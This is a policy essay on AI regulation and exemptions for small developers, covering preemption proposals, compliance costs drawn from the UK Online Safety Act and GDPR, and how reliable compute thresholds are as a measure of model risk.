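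Strong evidence shows that large companies help write the rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, finds that the most burdensome state proposals failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. New York's legislators, for example, dropped mandatory outside evaluation after fierce opposition. Khan notes that in June 2026 OpenAI published its proposals for a federal law the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders.

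Anthropic went further and wrote a bill. Politico published a leaked draft on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the draft required outside evaluators but let them certify themselves. To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have weighed a ban's harm to the developer. The department could never have set standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reports the reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas in bill form. Cimino also promised to revise the wording on state laws.

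The complaints about that bill do not quite fit the capture argument. Safety advocates objected that Anthropic had protected itself from the government, and few of them thought it had imposed costs on rivals. Sacks did make that second complaint. Both complaints suggest that a company will write rules to suit itself, which is a reason to have somebody else draft them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, draws that conclusion and still wants regulation. The same caution applies to a16z's roadmap, since a16z also has an interest in the law it outlines.

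Those who have influenced drafts do not yet control Congress, which has passed no frontier AI law. When Amodei appealed for legislation again in late 2026, his proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

The prediction that the threshold will fall has mixed support. Sacks warned in October that the 10^25 FLOP line in Anthropic's draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A successor to Apertus could cross that line, leaving only the revenue and spending test in Anthropic's June plan to exempt the university. Anthropic also wants officials to review the criteria at least once a year, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports. Chilson expects California's relief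 for small companies to "narrow or vanish" once politicians have the will.

A fixed compute threshold can also cover more developers over time. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

So far, rule-makers have mostly moved their thresholds away from small developers, as in SB 53, the European Commission's guidelines and the federal draft with its revenue floor. Small developers have reason to want the threshold fixed in the statute, but there is not yet evidence that legislators will break their promise to spare them.

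### What preemption would remove

Many supporters of regulating uses favor federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how developers make models, while leaving states free to police harmful uses. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* argues that differing state rules slow products down, because people expect a service to work the same way wherever they live.

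Washington has produced three main proposals since 2025.

| Proposal | What small developers would escape | What the public could lose | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Most state AI rules, on making models and on using them | State AI laws on matters such as hiring, with no federal law in their place | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Nothing until a court strikes down a law or a state gives way | Any state law that federal lawyers defeat or a state drops to keep its funding | In force, but the state frontier laws stand |
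| Three-year clause, June 2026 draft | State rules specifically on developing models | State audits, filings and faster incident reports, partly replaced by federal duties | Not enacted |

The moratorium, part of a large budget bill, would have kept states from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Negotiators shortened it from ten years to five before senators removed it in July 2025. Had it passed, California could not have enforced SB 53, but Illinois could also have lost its rules on AI in employment. People who favor regulating uses should have disliked that effect, since the moratorium would have blocked many of the rules aimed at uses.

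The executive order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. A president cannot repeal a state law, so a small developer has to keep complying during the lawsuits. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC, based in Washington, has contested every such federal move since the order. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws by statute.

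The three-year clause in the draft Great American AI Act is narrower. States could not enforce any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that general laws would survive, along with laws on distributing, offering or using AI after deployment. The clause would mainly affect the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. A university with a model the size of Apertus would gain nothing now, but it would be protected for three years if a state lowered its compute threshold. A nonprofit with a frontier model and revenue below the draft's floor would gain more, because it would be freed from its state duties at once.

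Under the draft, the public would lose the incident reports that these small developers must now send to California, and employees would lose their right to clear notice of the whistleblower rules. In return, large developers would face stricter audits than any state requires. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group still thought the draft did too little.

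The clause could also protect open developers less than closed ones. Posting weights for download is arguably "distribution", so a state might be able to regulate an open release but not the training before it. The Future of Privacy Forum expects disputes over where development ends.

On 23 July, Representatives Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its duties vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim notes that the Act too would displace the three state laws but spare state laws on child safety. Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity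 for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill the new Congress passes in 2027 will need the signature of a president who prefers light rules.

### When there is nobody to punish

A rule on uses can be enforced only if a court can reach the user. A regulator can find a bank that runs a model, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can use it to attack people in another country without giving the developer a name. Chilson concedes that whoever modifies an open model may be anonymous, and argues that the original developer should therefore not be responsible for the changes. That seems fair to the developer. But if the law also places no duties on making a model, nobody a court can find is responsible.

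Punishment also comes after the harm, and the offender may be unable to pay for the damage. California law counts $1 billion in property damage as catastrophic, and a court that took everything from an offender with $100,000 would recover 0.01% of that. Punishing people after the harm is tolerable for ordinary fraud, because police catch some offenders, courts can order repayment, and the punishment may deter other fraudsters. These remedies do little good after someone has released a pathogen.

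Supporters of the use-based view can point out that the law already punishes attempts and conspiracies, and that it restricts dangerous materials as well as their misuse. a16z argues that AI strengthens defenders along with attackers, and its proposed federal testing would give some warning before a disaster. But a16z does not say what should happen if testers find that an open model can help make a weapon, and a finding made after release would come too late.

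Rules on making models have gaps too. An American safety law would do little to stop a Chinese laboratory from posting its weights online, and an attacker could use that model instead. The case for regulating the making of models is therefore strongest where the law can reach the developer and the model would add a dangerous ability that people cannot already download. Few university models are likely to add such an ability today, and testing a model before release would be a way to check.

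### Where the allies part

The July 2026 letter in defence of open weights suited both people who would regulate only uses and those who want exemptions for open projects. Both groups want legislators to leave the publication of weights alone, and a16z's plan for shared public computing and datasets would help universities. The two groups disagree about how to treat other developers. Supporters of a named exemption can accept strict testing for a company that sells access to a closed model, and some would welcome it, while the use-based view would leave that company as free as a university.

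They also differ on a nonprofit's duties once it runs a model itself. Suppose a charity publishes a model and hosts a free chatbot built on it, which gives a user dangerous medical advice. An exemption for nonprofits might cover the chatbot, while a rule on uses would treat the charity as a deployer, like any company. Even so, a16z would let judges consider whether the charity's safeguards were reasonable for an organisation of its size.

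Chilson objects to California's revenue threshold on the grounds that a model's risk does not depend on its developer's revenue. The same reasoning counts against an exemption for universities. Chilson would prefer to exempt every developer, but a legislator who accepted the objection and still considered the model dangerous would have to cover start-ups and universities too.

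## What compliance costs a small body

The case for sparing small developers rests on the assumption that safety rules burden them far more, for their size, than they burden large companies. People who argue this often point to British internet forums, some of which closed or blocked British users as the Online Safety Act's first duties took effect in March 2025. Several have since reopened, and some commentators think their owners overestimated what the law required. The hours spent complying with the law are a separate burden from the fear of being punished under it.

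### The forums that closed

On 16 December 2024, the day Ofcom published its first set of rules under the Act, the operator of a cycling forum called London Fixed Gear and Single Speed announced that it would close. The operator, who posts on Mastodon as dee, was shutting down about 300 forum sites in all, which dee ran alone and at a loss. The sites had some 275,000 monthly users, nearly all in the UK. According to Computing's *Online Safety Act's obligations spark concern among small site owners*, the cycling forum had about 50,000 monthly users and was funded by donations of a few hundred pounds a month. The operator expected compliance to cost tens of thousands of pounds.

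Other owners made similar announcements over the next three months. Many appear in two lists: *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, from the website preservation group Archive Team, and *Online Safety Act*, from the Open Rights Group's Blocked. Melon Farmers, a campaign site, also followed some of the cases. The outcomes varied considerably.

| Site | What the owner announced | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
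| London Fixed Gear and Single Speed | Closure in March 2025 | Back online by September 2025 |
| The Hamster Forum | Closure on 16 March 2025 | Reopened two months later |
| Ready To Go, for Sunderland football fans | That the end was "nigh" | Stayed open |
| Charlbury in the Cotswolds | Closure of its debate board | The rest of the site continues |
| Dads With Kids | Closure on 16 March 2025 | Members moved to Discord, a commercial chat service |
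| The Chaos Engine | Closure on 16 March 2025 | An invitation-only forum and a Discord group replaced it |
| The Green Living Forum | Closure on 15 March 2025 | The owner directed members to another forum |

Reopening did not bring back all of the hamster forum's members. Its administrator wrote in *UK Online Safety Regulations and impact on Forums*, a discussion among people who run forums, that it had about 850 members before the closure, of whom only about 20 posted regularly. It reopened with 31 members and had 622 a year after the closure. The administrator had also closed a second forum, whose members moved to Discord, and wrote that this was "not the same".

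Other owners kept their sites but removed whatever seemed riskiest. According to Archive Team, a forum for the programming language Ada switched off private messages and began checking images before they appeared. Jon (2025), who owns the long-running forum Access World, closed its politics section in October 2025 "due to legal jeopardy". Few counts of closures include these losses.

Nobody has a reliable total of site closures. In September 2025, Gilbert, the Bennett School writer who tried out Ofcom's compliance materials, cited 22 closures, a figure from Neil Brown, a technology lawyer who documents them. Attenborough (2025), in *Hamster forum and local residents' websites shut down by new internet laws*, wrote of "dozens" in March 2025, but included sites that had blocked British users. Lewis Atkinson told MPs in December 2025, in the debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, that 300 small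 forums had reportedly closed or moved to larger platforms such as Facebook. The cycling forum's operator had planned to close the same number of sites, so the figure may largely reflect one person's decision.

The lists also contain errors. Anneliese Dodds, another MP, looked into some of the sites that had apparently suffered. One was a forum known for encouraging suicide, and another was still running with one part closed. Blocked has 15 entries, two of which describe the cycling forum and the platform that hosted it. It lists the technology forum Lobsters as shutting down, while Archive Team records only a plan to block British users.

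A low count can mislead too, because the lists miss closures that nobody announced or noticed, and forums that nobody started. Dividing 22 by the government's estimate of 25,000 UK providers does not give a closure rate either. Officials based that estimate on a sample from the official register of businesses, according to DSIT's *The Online Safety Act* (2024), the technology department's assessment of the law's costs, and many hobby forums are not businesses.

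### How long the work takes

When Gilbert retraced a forum owner's steps, he found the documents confusing as well as long. Links on Ofcom's website led him in circles between two guides, and terms such as "functionalities" made it hard to identify a forum owner's duties. Even so, he doubted that lightening the load would be worth the effort when so few forums had closed. He did not time the work, and he describes dreading the forms rather than filling them in, so his test is better evidence of how discouraging the process is at the start than of how many hours it takes. He also found that Rambling Readers, a books forum, had completed and published its risk assessment.

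The volunteer administrator of The Philosophy Forum, which opened in 2015, finished the process too. *Keeping an Independent Discussion Forum Alive Under the UK Online Safety Act* (2026) describes what it involved:

- new terms of use, with a minimum age of 13;
- a way for members to report posts, and a record of what moderators decided;
- a handbook for moderators;
- a written assessment of risks to children, which rated the forum as fairly low risk because it is mainly text and has no adult content.

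The old software kept no usable record of moderators' actions, so the administrator moved the forum to a different platform. That meant asking members to sign up again and writing code to turn years of discussions into an archive. The administrator had wanted to move anyway, so the Act did not cause all of this work. In the article, the administrator describes the paperwork as mostly a one-off effort and says the forum is stronger for it. But the administrator can program and had an active team of moderators, advantages many hobby forums lack.

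The Sunderland forum's administrator gave Atkinson a gloomier account. Ofcom had issued thousands of pages of guidance, which a volunteer must read without the compliance team a large company has. The rules also seemed to require a separate, documented complaints system, which trolls could fill with complaints to waste moderators' time.

DSIT has forecast the cost, in 2019 prices, of reading the rules, updating terms of service and working out how to judge illegal content.

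| Size of business | One-off cost if low risk | One-off cost if low risk, with no existing way to report posts | Share of UK businesses covered | Share of total cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (under 10 staff) | £3,720 | £4,620 | 80.8% | 5.3% |
| Small (10 to 49) | £7,200 | £8,100 | 4.9% | 0.7% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | £7,000 | £7,890 | 11.6% | 28.0% |
| Large (250 or more) | £18,300 | £19,300 | 2.7% | 65.9% |

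DSIT uses the last two columns to argue that small firms do not bear a disproportionate cost. But the costs in the first column are much higher per employee for micro-businesses than for large ones. A large business pays about five times as much as a micro-business but has more than 25 times as many staff. Spread over five people, £3,720 is £744 each, while £18,300 spread over 1,000 people is about £18 each. Medium and large firms bear most of the total because some of them must also pay for much more moderation.

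DSIT estimates that continuing costs will be £87 for most low-risk micro-businesses, but £6,040 for the one in forty that does not already assess risks. A volunteer forum is probably less likely than a company to assess risks already.

Officials had earlier expected much less work. Iptegrity's *2 billion cost to British businesses for Online Safety Bill* reports their estimate of two to six hours' reading at £20.66 an hour, or £41 to £124. The later figure covers more tasks, so the two are not directly comparable. But DSIT also raised its estimates because businesses said they might need legal advice, and it began valuing small firms' time at a chief executive's wage.

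The cycling forum feared a bill in the tens of thousands of pounds, which on these figures looks too high for a single forum. Donations of £300 a month come to £3,600 a year, about the same as DSIT's one-off cost for a low-risk micro-business. But the operator had around 300 sites, and Linklaters notes that providers had to assess each service they offered. If each site counted as a separate service and took four hours to assess, the work would have taken 1,200 hours, or 32 full working weeks.

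### The fear of a fine

The operator decided to close on the day the rules came out, three months before the deadline, and workload alone does not explain that decision. Brown told Computing that small sites should wait for clearer information, and that he did not think the Act threatened their existence. The operator gave personal liability as a reason alongside cost. Someone who runs a forum without setting up a company would have to pay any fine personally. The operator also feared that people banned from the forum would use the Act for revenge, since some had already made death threats and tried to have the site's web address deleted. The Philosophy Forum's administrator briefly considered moving to Discord for protection from personal liability.

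So far Ofcom has pursued other kinds of service. By the end of 2025 it had opened investigations into 92 services, and according to Linklaters most of that year's fines were in the tens of thousands of pounds. The largest was £1 million, imposed on AVS Group for failing to introduce effective age checks. The Philosophy Forum's administrator wrote in 2026 that Ofcom had not pursued any small community forum. According to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, an enforcement record kept by the law firm Reed Smith, a programme Ofcom began in September 2026 concentrates on adult and messaging services. Ofcom plans to extend it to smaller services only if they are high-risk.

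Suppose a harmless forum has a one in 1,000 chance of a £20,000 fine. The average cost of that risk is £20, far less than the value of the time spent on the forms. But the owner will either pay nothing or have to find £20,000, and the forum earns no income to make the risk worthwhile. The Act's maximum fine of £18 million makes the danger seem larger still. Closing a hobby forum can therefore be reasonable even for an owner who knows that a fine is very unlikely.

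Ofcom's assurances deal mostly with workload. It dropped some measures for smaller low-risk services after consulting on them, according to its *Our approach to developing codes measures*. It also expects the yearly review of a risk assessment to be fairly simple if little has changed, according to its *Volume 1 governance and risks management*. Shorter forms would have helped the Sunderland administrator, but they would not have removed the cycling forum operator's fear of a ruinous penalty. A low statutory cap on fines for individuals would do more to ease that fear, but it would also weaken the law against an individual who runs a dangerous site.

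Smith notes that complaints about the effect on small forums were still common in November 2026. The minister, Ian Murray, has promised that the government's review of the Act will consider the burden on low-risk services.

### Shutting out a whole country or state

Some services avoided the work and the risk by blocking users from the UK. lemmy.zip, a discussion site hosted in Finland, announced a block in February 2025, and repo.or.cz, which hosts code, began blocking in July. A site can do this cheaply by checking where a visitor's internet address appears to be. Blocking suits a service with few British users, but it would not have helped the cycling forum, whose users were nearly all in the UK.

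Bluesky, a social network with a small staff and over 35 million accounts, blocked access from Mississippi in August 2025, shortly after the US Supreme Court let the state enforce a law on social networks while a legal challenge continued. The law required them to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent for children, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Bluesky said it lacked the resources to build such a system. It also objected to the law's design, because the age checks applied to everyone who used the site. It had chosen to comply with the UK's Online Safety Act, which let it limit age checks to certain content and features.

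The block also cut off some people in neighbouring states because their mobile networks routed traffic through Mississippi, and Bluesky had to adjust how it located users. Bluesky had blocked only its own app, so developers of other apps on the same open network could make their own decisions. For similar laws in South Dakota and Wyoming the following month, Bluesky introduced age checks instead of blocking access. Its response seems to have depended on what each law required and how easily it could use an outside company's age checks.

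Blocking can also leave a regulator with few legal options. In July 2026, Ofcom (2026) announced that a suicide forum based outside the UK had blocked the vast majority of British users, and that it could take no further legal steps. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, asks for powers to seek court orders against services that have stopped breaking the law but could easily reopen to British users. Such powers would pose little risk to a harmless forum that blocked the UK.

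AI developers can also try to exclude users in a particular place. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not grant individuals or companies based in the EU the right to use the models. Such a licence can deter a hospital, but it does little to stop an individual from getting the weights. A university that releases an open model has the same problem if it wants to stay out of a jurisdiction.

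### What happened to apps and websites under the GDPR

The lists of closed forums don't show how many new ones people decided not to start. Research on an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives some idea of the effect on newcomers. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and governs how organisations of every size handle personal data, with some relief for small firms on record-keeping. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

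Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. They then built an economic model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them. It predicted that the GDPR would reduce both the use of apps and the benefit people get from them by about a third in the long run.

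The long-run loss is large because developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed. Suppose developers plan 1,000 apps, ten of which would become popular. If they knew which ten, a new legal cost would make them drop only the failures. Since they do not know, a cost that halves the number of launches also removes about five of the ten successes. The success of small AI projects may also be hard to predict. EleutherAI began as a chat server for volunteers, and few people in 2020 could have known that its models and data would become widely used.

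The study mostly compares the market before and after the law. Almost any app in the store could have European users, so few could serve as an unaffected comparison group. Google also tightened its own technical requirements for new apps in August 2018, which could account for part of the fall. Some of the apps that left may have handled data badly, in which case their departure was one of the law's aims. The long-run figures leave out whatever people gained in privacy.

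In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring visits, before and after the GDPR took effect. A week afterwards, the websites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, including those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17%.

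Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. Four companies with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% give

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000.

A rise of about 17% would take the total to around 3,500, which is roughly the total for shares of 50%, 27%, 15% and 8%. In that example, the largest company gains ten points and the others each lose share.

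The overall change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. The study measured websites' choices, not vendors' compliance costs, so a small vendor may have lost customers without spending more on compliance. Similarly, a nonprofit that is exempt from an AI law could lose users if they prefer a supplier with a large legal department.

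### What AI rules might cost

Published figures for the cost of a frontier safety framework or an outside audit are hard to find. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, and Illinois will not require audits until 2028. The available estimates are mostly for other duties.

The European Commission published estimates of compliance costs in 2021 with its proposal for the AI Act. They covered high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, because the rules on general-purpose models came later. For an average system worth €170,000, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and outside verification another €3,000 to €7,500, which together come to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. A supporting study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, estimated that a quality management system, a company's documented procedures for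 complying, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain.

The Center for Data Innovation's 2021 report *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* used these figures to calculate that a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000, and that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Technology companies that help fund the think tank's parent had an interest in lighter rules, while the Commission had an interest in defending its own proposal. CEPS researchers replied that the higher figure applied only to firms with no quality management system, and that many firms already had one. A ten-person laboratory is less likely to have one than an established manufacturer, so the higher figure may be closer to what it would face.

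The best guide to how much work it takes to report to a regulator is an American rule that never took effect. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the largest models answer questions every quarter about their training, security and test results. It estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total and expected to cover no more than 15 companies, which is about 333 hours each if all 15 were covered.

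Testing costs vary with how much expert time the tests need. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), academics who built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine benchmarks of practical skills, or around $4,400 per model. Those benchmarks do not test for weapons knowledge, but automated question sets on dangerous subjects cost money in the same way. Human experts add much more. Anthropic reported in 2023 that it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts to learn whether its model could give harmful biological information. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost more than $30,000. Anthropic supports safety laws, so it also has reason to make such testing look affordable.

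The cost of preparing the training data summary that the EU requires depends on a developer's records. The Apertus team, which publishes its data, posted a summary alongside its model. For a team that collected data from many places without keeping good records, most of the cost would be in tracing where the data came from.

### The same bill for two developers

Suppose a law required all of the items below from every developer, whatever its size. The reporting and testing hours come from the sources above, and the other quantities and prices are assumptions.

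| Item | How the cost is made up | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 400 staff hours at $100, and 50 hours of legal advice at $500 | $65,000 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 150 expert hours at $200, 300 staff hours at $100, and $5,000 of computing | $65,000 |
| Outside audit | Assumed price | $150,000 |
| Training-data summary and documentation | 200 staff hours at $100 | $20,000 |
| Reports to the regulator | 330 staff hours at $100 | $33,000 |
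| **Total** | | **$333,000** |

A company that spends $10 billion a year on AI would pay 0.0033% of that budget to comply. A nonprofit laboratory with ten staff, spending $1.5 million on salaries and $1 million on computing, would pay 13.3% of its budget, a share 4,000 times as large. Its staff would also spend 1,230 hours on compliance, about 33 working weeks for one person.

In practice, the company's compliance costs would grow with the number and ability of its models. If it had to spend 100 times as much, or $33.3 million, that would still be 0.33% of its budget. The nonprofit's costs would take up a share of its own budget 40 times as large.

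The nonprofit's compliance cost depends heavily on which duties apply. The audit makes up 45% of the total, and without it the share falls to 7.3%. If the nonprofit had to produce only the data summary and documentation, the share would be 0.8%. That is closer to its position under present law, because a model trained for $1 million would be far below the compute threshold in the American state laws and, if open-source, would be subject to only two duties in the EU.

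## Whether size is a fair measure of risk

High compliance costs are a reason to spare small organisations only if they are also less dangerous than large ones. A size threshold can fail by leaving out a small organisation that does harm, or by covering a large one that does none. British platform law has come close to the first failure with suicide forums and to the second with Wikipedia. Based on new figures for how much computing AI models need, the compute thresholds in AI law also seem to be becoming less reliable.

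### Britain's "small but risky" services

The Online Safety Act gives every user-to-user service basic duties and gives Category 1 services more. While the bill was in the House of Lords in 2023, Baroness Morgan, a Conservative peer, proposed letting ministers put a small service in Category 1 because of the danger it posed. The government had argued that there was too little evidence for this. According to *Categorisation of services in the Online Safety Act*, Morgan replied that Ofcom's own road map had already identified small platforms that gave cause for concern, and that the amendment would "not compel Ofcom to add burdens to all small platforms". Peers from several parties wanted the additional duties to cover small sites devoted to suicide, extremism or eating disorders. Parliament changed the bill to let ministers define Category 1 without a minimum number of users.

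Ofcom did not use that freedom. Its March 2024 *Categorisation research and advice* recommended two routes into Category 1. A service would qualify if it had more than 34 million monthly UK users and a content recommender, meaning software that chooses which posts each user sees. It would also qualify with more than seven million users if it had a recommender and let people forward or share posts. Under this advice, no feature, however risky, would put a service with fewer than seven million users in Category 1.

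Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, raised the gap with Ofcom that September, describing such services as an area of concern in *'Small but risky' online services under the Online Safety Act* (Kyle, 2024). Dawes answered the next day that Ofcom had already planned early action against them. Charities including Samaritans, Mind and the Molly Rose Foundation wrote to the prime minister, Keir Starmer, urging the government to reject Ofcom's advice. The Mental Health Foundation's *Rowing back on Online Safety Act risks further lives* linked a single website to at least 97 deaths in the UK.

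Kyle accepted the advice in December 2024 (*Categorisation of services*). When MPs debated the regulations on 4 February 2025, Kirsty Blackman of the Scottish National Party asked whether the government was ignoring the will of Parliament, and the Liberal Democrat Martin Wrigley agreed that it was (Hansard, *Draft Online Safety Act 2023*, 2025). Critics made the same complaint in *Background briefing*, written for the Lords debate.

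The government had a legal argument, because the Act tells the minister to consider how easily, quickly and widely content spreads, and content on a forum with a few thousand members spreads little. Category 1 would also have been a weak remedy for the sites that worried campaigners. Its extra duties include giving adults tools to filter out content that encourages suicide and applying the service's own terms consistently. People who join a forum to discuss methods of suicide are unlikely to turn the filter on, and the owner can write terms that permit the discussion. Campaigners still had a reason to want the designation, because it would have brought closer supervision by Ofcom.

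Ofcom has since acted against such a forum without it. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025), it opened a case on 9 April 2025 against a provider that it has chosen not to name. The forum's owner then tried to block British visitors, but Ofcom found the block ineffective. In February 2026 Ofcom provisionally found that the provider had not properly assessed the risk of illegal content or promptly removed it, duties described in SCL's *Ofcom provisionally finds suicide forum in breach of Online Safety Act* (2026). On 13 May it fined the provider £950,000. MLex's *Suicide forum faces £950,000 UK online safety fine, court-block threat* (2026) reported that people in the UK could still open the site and that Ofcom was preparing to ask a court to restrict access.

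According to *Dedicated discussion forums and the Online Safety Act*, the case took 13 months to reach a fine, and most forums of this kind are small and based overseas. Category 1 status would not have made it easier for Ofcom to reach a foreign owner. Ofcom had legal powers from the start only because the Act's basic duties apply to services of any size.

The Category 1 regulations also nearly covered Wikipedia, a large service that few people consider dangerous. Littlewood and Miah (2026), in *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*, explain that the register of 10 July is based on user numbers and features, though it does not include Wikipedia.

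A misplaced size threshold does less harm under the British Act than it would under the American state laws on AI. A dangerous forum below the Category 1 threshold still has to assess its risks and remove illegal content. A developer whose models were all trained with 10^26 FLOP or less has no duties under the state frontier laws, however dangerous the models are. The EU's law is closer to the British one, because the European Commission can move a capable model into the upper tier whatever its training compute.

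### Why legislators chose training compute

Legislators wanted a measure that a developer could know before training began. Developers choose a model's number of parameters and training tokens in advance and can multiply them to get the FLOP, but they can't test what the model can do until it exists. An auditor can also check a compute figure against records of which chips ran and for how long. Most small developers can't afford to reach large totals.

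The other reason was a link between computing and ability. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a text, a stage called pretraining. They measure its errors with a number called the loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. For a single token,

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the right token).

A model that gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains that loss falls predictably as developers increase model size, data and compute, roughly along a power law:

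loss ≈ k × compute^(−b),

where k and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. The loss of 2.08 falls to 1.85, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 6.4 instead of one in eight.

Small improvements in prediction have come with large improvements in what models can do, so compute became a rough guide to ability. It has always been rough because the power law predicts a model's loss from compute, and nobody has a formula that converts a loss of, say, 1.85 into the probability that the model can help someone make a weapon.

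### Frontier models below the threshold

Anthropic has published evidence that the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP already misses some leading models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less compute than this, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributes this mainly to better algorithms, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) adds that many of these models used considerably less, and that Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes training after pretraining. State laws count that training too, so it would not push the models over the threshold.

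These models are therefore not frontier models under state law, and Anthropic can release them without publishing California's transparency report. Anthropic's most powerful models may be above the compute threshold. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Claude Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP. If so, Anthropic is a large frontier developer because of its strongest models, though much of what it sells is below the threshold.

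A regulator would also need a company's own records to check its training compute, because outside estimates can be wrong. Kaplan notes that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. One commenter replying to backslashN had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, three times the threshold, and lowered the estimate after reading the post.

### Other ways to gain ability

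Reinforcement learning, like better algorithms, has made compute a worse guide. Developers use it after pretraining, and it can add a great deal of ability without improving the loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining losses were almost the same, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. The gaps are approximate because the companies measure loss on different texts and Anthropic tested the models under differing settings.

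The state laws include reinforcement learning in their totals, so accounting for it is less of a problem for a FLOP threshold than for a limit based on loss. But a FLOP used for reinforcement learning may add more or less ability than one used for pretraining, so two models with the same total can differ widely in ability.

Distillation adds almost nothing to the total. Suppose a closed model uses 500 billion parameters on each token and writes 100 billion tokens of worked answers. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 10^23 FLOP. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on those answers takes another

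6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

Together they come to about 1.4 × 10^23, which would add 2% to the compute of the larger Apertus model. The smaller model could gain far more from this than from 2% more ordinary training, though it would not acquire all of its teacher's abilities.

A model's ability also depends partly on how much computing people use when they run it. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. If it writes 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000, it uses 100 times as much computing on that answer, none of which counts as training. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on its index of ability since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the faster progress to 2024, when laboratories were turning to reasoning and reinforcement learning.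 That shift may have caused the faster progress, but the timing doesn't prove it, because other methods were improving too.

### The same ability for less computing

To estimate how quickly algorithms improve, researchers have to separate progress due to better methods from progress due to larger training runs. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by first putting many benchmarks on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. They then looked at how ability rose with compute and with time. As a simplified example, suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points, and a year of better methods adds 7.8 points at the same compute. The year then has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(7.8/10), or about six.

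Ho and colleagues' estimate is roughly sixfold a year. If an ability needs 10^26 FLOP in December 2026, it would need

10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2027, and

10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2028.

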